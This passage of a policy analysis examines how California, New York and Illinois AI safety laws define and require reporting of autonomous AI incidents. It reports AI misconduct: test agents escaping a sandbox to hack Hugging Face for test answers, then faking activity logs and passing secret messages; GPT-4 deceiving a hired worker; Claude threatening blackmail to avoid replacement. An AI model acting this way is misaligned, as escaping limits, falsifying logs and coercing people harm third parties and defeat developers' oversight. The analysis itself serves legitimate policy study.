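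The official record contains little explanation of why autonomous conduct needed its own clause. The bill's findings warn about AI that is "not properly subject to human controls", but their examples are weapons of mass destruction and cyber weapons. The Senate Judiciary Committee said the bill focused mainly on the harm that powerful models could do "in the hands of malicious actors". Wiener's statement to the committee refers to serious risks to public safety without distinguishing misuse from other causes.

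The Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of the bill, told senators about new agents "taking hundreds of independent actions without human oversight". It also quoted METR, a nonprofit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that developers of more capable systems now needed to check whether those systems could copy themselves autonomously or cause catastrophic harm, because it was "no longer obvious that they won't be able to". This was a reason to test for autonomous abilities, as the bill would have required, but not evidence that any model had used them to commit a crime.

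The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned that a loss of control over autonomous systems could end in human extinction. The committee called the bill "a strong framework for effective oversight" in the face of that danger. But neither autonomy clause uses the phrase "loss of control", and both would cover events far short of it, such as $500 million of damage caused by a model that its developers could switch off at any moment.

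Staff of the Assembly Judiciary Committee gave a more modest reason for strict oversight, according to California Insider's *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats Up AI Debate*. They said that highly trained models are unpredictable and the stakes are high. That argument doesn't depend on a risk of extinction or on a model having aims of its own. It fits the incident clause well, because developers who can't fully predict what a model will do need some way to learn from what it has done.

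### The objection that the danger was hypothetical

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, objected that the bill would force developers to write "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that this contradicted public warnings from industry leaders and prominent scientists, and quoted Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, in support of the bill. The reply shows that well-informed people took the danger seriously, but it does not include an actual case, which the Chamber said was missing.

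*What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, published in support of the bill, conceded that the abilities in question were ones "that models currently do not possess", though models might acquire them within a couple of years. The disagreement was therefore about whether to legislate before they did. Both committees quoted a think tank, the Center for New American Security, which argued that if governments waited for concrete harm, regulation would almost certainly come too late. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* disagreed, calling the bill a "light attack" on the foundations of the digital economy and arguing that supporters had not met the high burden of proof such a step required.

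The strength of evidence needed to justify precautions depends partly on how burdensome they are. Wiener said the duties would affect only a handful of companies and followed practices that the leading ones already used. The California Chamber of Commerce answered that the requirements were vague and would expose developers to liability for failing to foresee what others did with their models. It argued that responsibility should rest with "the user who intended to do harm". That is a reasonable position on misuse, but it does not address unrequested behaviour, where no such user exists. Those cases were the best justification for the autonomy clauses.

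In August 2024, eight members of Congress from California, all Democrats like Newsom and Wiener, urged the governor in a letter to veto the bill if it passed. They thought it focused on extreme misuse and hypothetical existential risks while neglecting problems AI was already causing, such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. They also thought the methods for testing AI safety were too immature to support legal duties.

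The complaint about testing is more serious than the one about neglected problems, since California could pass other laws on deepfakes and did so that year. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the bill but had made a related point about testing. It told the Senate committee that the $500 million threshold would be extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing, and it wanted to replace the figure with tests for the dangerous behaviour itself. That seems right for autonomous crime, because a laboratory can observe whether an agent breaks into a computer without being asked, while the eventual cost depends mostly on whose computer it is.

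### The veto

Newsom's veto message did not object to either autonomy clause. His main complaint was that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

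Wiener replied that leading AI experts had helped to craft the bill, and called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis absurd. The evidence on autonomy in 2024 partly supported both sides. Researchers had measured growing abilities in AI agents, but nobody could point to a crime that a model had committed unasked on anything near the scale the bill covered. The intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show that models do break into systems without being asked, but not that these break-ins cause damage on that scale.

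Rules based on where a system operates, which Newsom preferred, are weak against unrequested behaviour. A model in a test environment makes no critical decisions and may handle no sensitive data, so it would look low-risk until it escaped that environment. A rule based on a model's size applies from the start of training, wherever the model runs.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend a policy on frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became California's current law. It changed SB 1047's wording from "limited" human oversight to "no meaningful" human oversight.

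## The enacted laws of California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), Senator Scott Wiener's second AI safety bill, on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing the first. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy its main definitions almost word for word. In all three states, nearly the same definitions therefore determine which acts by an AI system a developer must plan for and which it must report, and none of them depends on whether a user requested the act.

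SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. It requires developers to publish safety plans, follow those plans and report certain incidents, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent disasters. SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Any further training of an existing model counts toward that total, and SB 1047's minimum cost has been dropped. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million.

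### Three routes to "catastrophic risk"

In place of SB 1047's "critical harm", SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

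1. giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is either a cyberattack or, had a human done it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
3. "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere and from lawful federal government activity. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

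The clause on unsupervised conduct combines the supervision test with the crime-if-human test, as SB 1047's harm clause did, but both tests are now harder to meet. SB 1047 required only that supervision be "limited". SB 53's clause applies only when there is no meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision, so any one of the three takes the conduct outside it. Suppose the watched break-in had caused a billion dollars in damage. The employee did nothing to stop it, but the developer could argue that the employee provided meaningful oversight because they understood what was happening and could have ended it. If a court agreed, the clause would not apply, even though the wholesaler lost as much as it would have with nobody watching.

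SB 1047 covered any Penal Code crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, while SB 53 names four crimes, which do not include arson, vandalism or manslaughter. If an AI agent managing a hospital's electricity cut power to the ventilators to save energy, any resulting deaths might fall outside SB 53's clause, because a person who did the same without meaning to kill anyone might be guilty only of manslaughter. A short list does help developers know what to test for.

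The statute does not define "cyberattack", but the word covers some of what the list omits. The supervision test applies to cyberattacks too, which was a late change. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 draft covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition about supervision. The final text covers an attack that a hacker leaves the model to carry out, but not one in which the hacker takes expert advice from the model and carries out each step personally, however much damage follows.

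SB 53's clause on evading control can apply even if the model commits no crime and is supervised. It is the closest the law comes to testing whether the user requested the conduct, because a model that escapes its user's control is presumably doing something the user does not want. But an agent can also do unwanted things while remaining under control. In the shortcut break-in, the agent gets past the login of a wholesaler that is neither its developer nor its user, but the manager could still have switched the agent off. The userless break-in fits the clause better if the developer had confined the agent to a test environment and the agent got out.

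The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in a September 2025 analysis why autonomy belongs in the definition. The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto had advised legislators to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed. The committee reasoned that frontier models can operate "with minimal or no human prompting", and so could commit crimes, deceive users or evade control in ways that earlier technologies could not. This is a sensible reason to single out autonomy, but it concerns what someone asked the model to do, while the clause it supports concerns how closely people supervise the model.

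### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Developers do not have to report every catastrophic risk as it arises. What they must report is a "critical safety incident", which the California Legislature defined as any of the following:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk;
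3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if two further conditions hold.

The deception clause applies only if the behaviour occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A loss of control is reportable under this clause only if it injures someone, though one minor injury is enough. An agent could copy itself to servers that its developer cannot reach and run there for months. That could meet even the demanding definition of loss of control that Bengio and colleagues use, but the developer would have nothing to report under this clause until the agent injured someone. The statute does not define "loss of control", so it is unclear whether the phrase means the same as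 "evading the control" of a developer or user.

Property damage alone makes an event reportable only if a catastrophic risk materialises, which requires more than $1 billion in damage. If an unsupervised agent destroyed $900 million of property and injured nobody, the developer would probably not have to report it. A developer might also argue that a disaster nobody predicted was not "foreseeable" and so was never a catastrophic risk. That argument weakens as more companies publish plans that describe such disasters.

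Only the deception clause applies without any actual harm, and its wording excludes a good deal:

- The model must use deception. An agent that openly exploits a flaw in its restrictions has subverted its developer's controls without deceiving anyone.
- The developer must be the target. When Mythos 5 behaved in potentially deceptive ways toward a software maintainer in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, its target was an outsider, so that behaviour would not qualify.
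- The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior". If a developer was testing a model's coding skill and the model unexpectedly hid its actions from the monitoring system, the exception arguably would not apply.
- The deception must be evidence of a greater risk of a disaster on the statute's scale. The developer is the first to judge whether it is.

The original break-in at the wholesaler, in which an agent copies a price list, would therefore not be reportable in any of its four versions unless the agent also deceived its developer.

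Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule is narrow because it applies only to critical safety incidents, most of which involve harm that has already happened. For example, if a developer loses control of an agent that is about to shut down a hospital's equipment but has not yet hurt anyone, the rule does not apply unless the agent has also deceived the developer.

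### Planning duties and internal use

Large frontier developers must plan for much more than they must report. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased model weights, the response to critical safety incidents, and the catastrophic risk from internal use of models. This last subject includes risks from "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

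The planning duty applies before anyone is hurt, because it requires a company to describe what it does about the risk that a model will evade the company's monitoring. If a model does so and injures nobody, the company must report the event only if the event meets every condition of the deception clause.

A company could narrow this gap through its own framework. SB 53 makes it a violation for a developer not to follow its framework, so a developer that promised to notify the state of every escape from a test environment could face a penalty for breaking that promise. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the law sets no particular standards for these frameworks, and a company worried about penalties has a reason to promise little. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told the committee that the bill would formalise practices that leading developers already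 followed. Without it, Anthropic argued, competition could push those developers to scale back their safety and disclosure programmes.

The planning duty covers fewer companies than the reporting duty, which applies to frontier developers of any revenue. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, which face up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring a case. A developer with $400 million in revenue must report a fatal loss of control within 15 days but faces no civil penalty under SB 53 if it fails to.

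SB 53's main public disclosure, the transparency report, is due only when a company deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. A model used only inside the company never requires one. The committee thought this mattered because the most serious risks might emerge well before release. The law therefore requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, though a developer can choose another reasonable schedule.

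The statute keeps these summaries confidential by limiting access to officials who need the information and exempting the summaries from public records requests. The July draft would have required developers to publish the assessments themselves, but the September amendments replaced publication with private summaries to the state. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still called quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain them.

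SB 53 does not define "internal use", so a developer might argue that a training run or a test is development, not use. That argument would be relevant to the break-in that involved no user. It would affect the summaries more than the definition of catastrophic risk, which expressly includes risk from a model's "development".

### How the duty to report became narrower

The two committee analyses, written about two months apart, show how much the bill changed before it became law.

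| Provision | July 2025 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | More than 100 people | More than 50 people |
| Autonomous crime | "Limited human intervention"; extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony | "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Interference with weights | Reportable without any harm | Reportable only if death or bodily injury results |
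| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury or financial or property damage | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

Every change in the table except the lower casualty threshold narrowed the law or probably did. The July draft's loss-of-control clause already required harm but set no minimum amount, so it would have been reportable if an agent escaped its developer's control and caused even a small financial loss, such as a modest bill on someone else's servers.

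The committee says only that limiting some incidents to "those that actually result in harm" was one of several changes made "to address opposition concerns". It does not identify who objected to the wider definition or why. Other changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. The trade groups' remaining complaints were about other aspects of reporting. They thought that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, that $1 million was too much for a possible paperwork error, and that businesses should have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

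A narrow definition is defensible because near misses are harder to identify than injuries, and a company should be able to tell when the law requires a report. But SB 53 penalises a failure to report, not the incident itself, and the reports are confidential. For an honest developer, a wider definition would mainly have meant some extra paperwork and the risk that the state would pass a damaging report on to other agencies.

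The narrow definition also fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. SB 53's findings describe incident reporting as a way for government to respond when dangerous new capabilities emerge, and the committee wanted the system to identify potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". Because three of the four incident types require actual harm, early warning from mandatory incident reports depends almost entirely on the deception clause.

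That clause is narrow enough to exclude two of the committee's own examples of models evading oversight. GPT-4 told a hired worker that it was a vision-impaired human, and in one experiment Claude threatened blackmail to avoid being replaced. The first would not be reportable because GPT-4 deceived an outsider, and the second because the experiment was a test of this kind of behaviour. Excluding staged tests makes sense, since developers already publish many of their results. It is harder to decide whether to exclude unplanned incidents that fall just outside the clause.

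*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. It concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. This conclusion comes from largely sympathetic writers, one of whom helped lead the expert group whose recommendations shaped the law. SB 53 has no built-in way to fix the problem. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this requirement does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident".

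### New York adopts the request test, then drops it

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California had settled the final wording of its own law. The June text, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), borrowed heavily from SB 1047. It defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages, through weapons of mass destruction or a model's own conduct. That conduct had to occur with "no meaningful human intervention" and be a crime if a human did it. The text described these crimes in the same broad terms as SB 1047.

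The word "intervention" alone sets a different standard from California's longer phrase. The June text would probably have covered the break-in that the employee watched, if it were large enough, because the employee never intervened. SB 53 probably does not cover it.

The June text also copied SB 1047's request test word for word. Developers would have had to report autonomous, unrequested behaviour if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". This was an improvement on SB 1047, which required the event itself to increase the risk. Under New York's wording, behaviour that revealed a danger the developer had underestimated would have been reportable even if nobody was hurt.

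The deadline was 72 hours after a company learned of an incident or had grounds to reasonably believe one had occurred. Zvi, a blogger who supported the bill, read the incident clause as covering cases where "something in your safety protocols goes wrong" in a way that increases concern about risk. He thought a company could comply by writing a couple of sentences. The penalties were much larger than California's: up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

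The June text also prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included a developer's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. A company could therefore have broken the law by using a dangerous model for its own everyday work.

Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the legislature compromised through "chapter amendments", a state procedure in which the governor signs the original bill and the legislature then passes a second one with the agreed changes. Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*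 (2026). The original was due to take effect on 19 March, its ninetieth day as law, so on a literal reading the request test may have been in force in New York for about a week.

The New York State Legislature's amending bill, *A. 9449*, repealed the June text and replaced it with California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. The bill dropped the request test, the clause on failed controls and the ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

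Hochul explained the rewrite in a memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), which said the original bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". That criticism could apply to the request test, since the bill did not define "user" or "autonomously". But the replacement does not define "loss of control", "cyberattack" or "meaningful" either, so vagueness can only be part of the reason for the rewrite. Consistency with California seems at least as important. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that most of the changes aligned New York's law with California's, and a developer operating in both states would benefit from a single set of definitions.

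New York's lawmakers kept their 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, along with the reasonable-belief standard. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the governor had proposed California's 15-day deadline and wanted to require reports only when an incident had definitely taken place. New York will receive reports sooner than California and on less certain evidence, but about the same small class of events. The maximum penalty fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

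The amended law may be easier to expand than California's. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements to support safety and transparency. The office could not rewrite the statutory definition of a critical safety incident, but it might be able to require separate reports on near misses. A developer would probably object that the legislature had just removed such a duty. Starting in 2028, the office must also publish an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the law.

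### Illinois adds audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Springfield Business Journal describes the signing as part of a state-led push for a national framework in the absence of federal legislation. The law lists the same three routes to catastrophic risk and the same four kinds of incident as California's. Under both laws, a loss of control must cause death or bodily injury to count as that kind of incident.

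| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Deadline if an incident poses imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
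| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

In New York and Illinois, as in California, only large developers face penalties for failing to report. Both states also require the confidential summaries on internal use, every three months by default.

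*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits. A large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

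Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators amended the audit provisions to address concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who could act as an auditor and what an audit should include, and moved a 2027 start date to 2028. The duty to have a framework also begins in 2028, so developers in Illinois will have to report incidents for a year before state law requires a plan for handling them. Large developers will already have plans because California requires them.

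An audit lets an outsider check whether a company follows its own plan, including the part about models that circumvent oversight during internal use. California mostly has to rely on what developers disclose and what whistleblowers report. But the Illinois audit covers only compliance with Section 10 of the law, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The duty to report incidents is in Section 15, so an auditor would not have to check whether a developer had reported every critical safety incident it found. The auditor would still examine how the developer identifies these incidents, because the framework must describe this.

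The Illinois law is not entirely consistent about whether audits cover incident reports. Section 17 lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal law, if one ever exists, but only if that law requires audits of "critical safety incident reporting" at least as strict as those in Illinois. This wording suggests that the Illinois audits cover incident reports. An auditor could cite it as a reason to review them, but a developer could refuse by citing the plain wording of Section 10.

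## The 2026 Hugging Face breach tested against the state laws

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had told the agents to attack targets inside a closed test, but they left the test and attacked Hugging Face without being told to. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, but the state's view was that OpenAI did not have to report the breach. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect, but they define a critical safety incident in the same way, so a similar breach in 2027 would raise the same reporting problem there.

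### What happened

Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible when it announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. It was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' or partners' data, and had informed law enforcement.

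On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI later said it had never intended to release. The company was testing the models' full hacking ability, so it left out the filters that normally stop them from pursuing high-risk cyber activity and used versions less likely to refuse. It confined the models to an isolated environment with no direct access to the internet. The models got past these restrictions and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.

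OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, and was already containing the damage when OpenAI's staff contacted it. The California Assembly's background paper for legislators, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), quotes a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI later found that the models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident.

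KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models were instructed to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another company. The outcome of a request test would depend on this distinction.

### The categories that require harm

Shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the breach with the four categories of critical safety incident. They concluded that three clearly did not apply, because those require actual harm of a kind or size the breach did not cause.

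The category for interference with model weights applies only if someone dies or is injured. The agents were looking for test answers, and nobody was hurt.

**A catastrophic risk that materialises.** The agents' conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk fairly well. They carried out a cyberattack, apparently without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control, which would meet the conduct part of the definition on its own. But this category also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and Hugging Face's known losses are far below that.

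**Loss of control.** This category also requires death or bodily injury, so it does not apply even if OpenAI lost control of its models. It is less clear whether OpenAI did. At a California Assembly hearing on 10 August, John Lindsay of OpenAI said the phrase had both technical and legal meanings, and he declined to classify the incident before the company finished its investigation. The factors he listed included whether a model was pursuing its assigned objective and whether humans could contain it. The agents never stopped trying to pass the test, which favours OpenAI on the first factor. However, they operated outside the test environment for days, which is less favourable on the second, although OpenAI could still shut the test down.

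An earlier draft of SB 53, from July 2025, made a loss of control reportable if it caused any financial or property damage. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines and brought in outside forensic specialists, which must have cost money. If the breach was a loss of control, OpenAI would probably have had to report it under that draft.

### The deception clause

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer, and it does not require harm. It applies only if the deception subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

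Arnold and Llerena thought the evidence of deception was ambiguous. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information, which is arguably deceptive. But they might simply have used every available means of solving the task, and nothing public at the time showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

In late August, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published a study of the agents' behaviour. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

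The faked logs make it much easier to argue that the agents deceived OpenAI. The agents' purpose still matters, because the clause covers deception that subverts "controls or monitoring". False entries that concealed the agents' activity from OpenAI's security staff would fit that wording. If the entries only made a stolen answer look like honest work, OpenAI could say that the agents deceived the people grading the test but did not subvert its monitoring. That distinction seems weak, since a developer tests a model partly to decide what controls it needs.

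The study is useful evidence of what the agents did, but not of when OpenAI learned of it. That date matters under SB 53 because, if the breach was reportable, the 15-day reporting deadline would have run from the date of discovery. OpenAI limited the investigators to activity from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated the problem.

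### Does the law exclude safety tests?

SB 53's exception for evaluations appears only in the deception clause, and it covers a deceptive act only if the act occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. If a test injured somebody, the developer might still have to report it under another category. Two news outlets described the exception more broadly than the statute does. KQED reported in July that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described the reporting rules as covering incidents outside an evaluation.

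Arnold and Llerena read the exception narrowly. OpenAI designed its test to draw out hacking skill on a specific task in a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, the company had not contemplated an attack on a real business, let alone designed the test to produce one. On this reading, the exception doesn't apply and the breach may still be reportable.

Arnold and Llerena's interpretation is more convincing, though OpenAI could reply that it invited the models to defeat security controls by asking for sophisticated attacks and removing the usual filters. "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, and a test of hacking skill is not a test of deception. The broader reading would also have the odd result that a developer had less to report when it tested a model's most dangerous abilities with the fewest safeguards, which is when an escape would be most serious.

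### Increased catastrophic risk

Arnold and Llerena considered the last condition the hardest to meet. Autonomous hacking ability raises the potential consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in AI models. The breach caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, far less than the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses the statute describes.

OpenAI's own disclosure supports the opposite argument. The company called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said it implied that "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". A regulator could reasonably conclude that the models were more dangerous outside the laboratory than anyone had previously established.

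SB 53 does not specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk. If the baseline is what OpenAI believed the risk to be the day before, the breach probably qualifies, because it revealed a danger the company had underestimated. If the baseline is how dangerous the models actually were, the risk may not have increased, since they had the same abilities before the attack. OpenAI could also point out that it lowered the risk by deactivating the prototype afterwards. The word "demonstrates" favours the first baseline, because a break-in can demonstrate a risk without causing it.

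The breach might therefore meet every condition, particularly after METR's findings, but a developer could understandably conclude otherwise. Arnold and Llerena object to the clause's structure because a company often can't tell whether its model practised deception or posed a greater risk until somebody has investigated, and reporting laws exist partly to prompt that investigation. The deadlines in New York and Illinois reduce this problem slightly, because they can start when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

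### The state's answer

At the 10 August hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs that committee, asked whether the state's reporting portal had received anything. The reply came from Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic to share information, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold".

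Snow had already told the hearing that no attacker was behind the recent intrusions and that no human had directed them, which he said made them different from the cyber threats his office usually briefed legislators on. This did not change the duty to report, however. He acknowledged that the information had come from voluntary disclosures that existing law did not require.

His answer deserves only limited weight as an interpretation of SB 53, because he gave no reasons for it. Bauer-Kahan responded by listing the thresholds as she understood them: computing power, spending, injury or death to 50 people, and a billion dollars in damage. SB 53 has no spending threshold, and her list omitted the deception clause. The legislators' background paper also omitted it, describing reportable incidents as those that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Snow did not correct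 the list. The office may have considered deception privately, but nobody mentioned it in this exchange, although it was the only category that might have applied. METR's findings about the faked logs also came after the exchange.

A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the Legislature did not mean SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident falls outside the law. Governor Newsom's office replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the annual review that the law requires does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the Legislature would have to change the definition itself.

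The state might still learn more about the breach from another source. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. OpenAI said it would review the incident under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, and that review could lead to such an assessment. The summary might be more informative than an incident report, which according to Arnold and Llerena needs to include little more than the date and a brief description.

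### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach, because an incident could trigger it in several ways. The bill's harm clause would not have applied, since the damage was far below $500 million. Wiener's claim depends on the bill's separate definition of a safety incident, which included autonomous behaviour "other than at the request of a user" if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

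The bill did not define "user", and OpenAI's test had no customer. The employees who set the task are the most likely users, since they told the models what to do. Arguing that only customers are users would not help OpenAI, because the test would then have had no user, and the break-in would meet the bill's condition that no user requested it.

**Did anyone request the break-in?** If the employees were the users, a court would have to compare the break-in with their instructions. OpenAI says its evaluation prompts models to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", which on its own is a request to hack. But the employees had cut the model off from the internet, so they were hardly asking it to attack a company there. They were also trying to measure the model's skill, so they would not have wanted it to steal the answers.

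Lindsay told the August hearing that newer systems could work with less human direction, but that this did not mean a model "independently chooses a target". That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's disclosure about this case, which states that the models inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions and then looked for a way to get them. The agents picked the target themselves, within a type of activity that OpenAI had chosen. Nobody requested the break-in, unless an instruction to hack one thing counts as permission to hack anything.

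Wiener's claim is weakest on whether the breach increased the risk of a critical harm. On a strict reading, the breach showed what the models could do without making a disaster more likely. The agents pursued a narrow goal, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it distributes.

For several days, agents with strong hacking skills and reduced safeguards were active inside a company that supplies models and data to many others. Had they altered a popular model, the damage could have spread well beyond Hugging Face. The risk was arguably higher while they had that access than while they were confined, even though the worst did not happen. Whether it was "demonstrably" higher would depend on what they could have changed.

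SB 1047 also treated a critical failure of technical or administrative controls as a safety incident. The breach fits that description whether or not a user requested it, because the controls on OpenAI's test environment failed to contain the models. This may be one of the other triggers Wiener had in mind. The problem of increased risk remains, however, because the bill applied that condition to every kind of incident.

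If the models were large enough to fall under the bill, Wiener is probably right that OpenAI would have had to report, but the text is open to dispute. New York's original RAISE Act would have given him a better case because it required only "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk", which OpenAI's description of the breach arguably provides.

Reporting the breach is also different from preventing it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have made it possible to start setting up mandatory audits and would have required companies to do more to prevent such incidents. An auditor might have noticed weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment, especially if there were warning signs in May. But the bill's ban on unreasonably dangerous uses exempted evaluations, and its annual audits would have begun only in 2026. It is hard to know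 whether an auditor would have found these weaknesses before the agents did.

### What Anthropic and Meta disclosed

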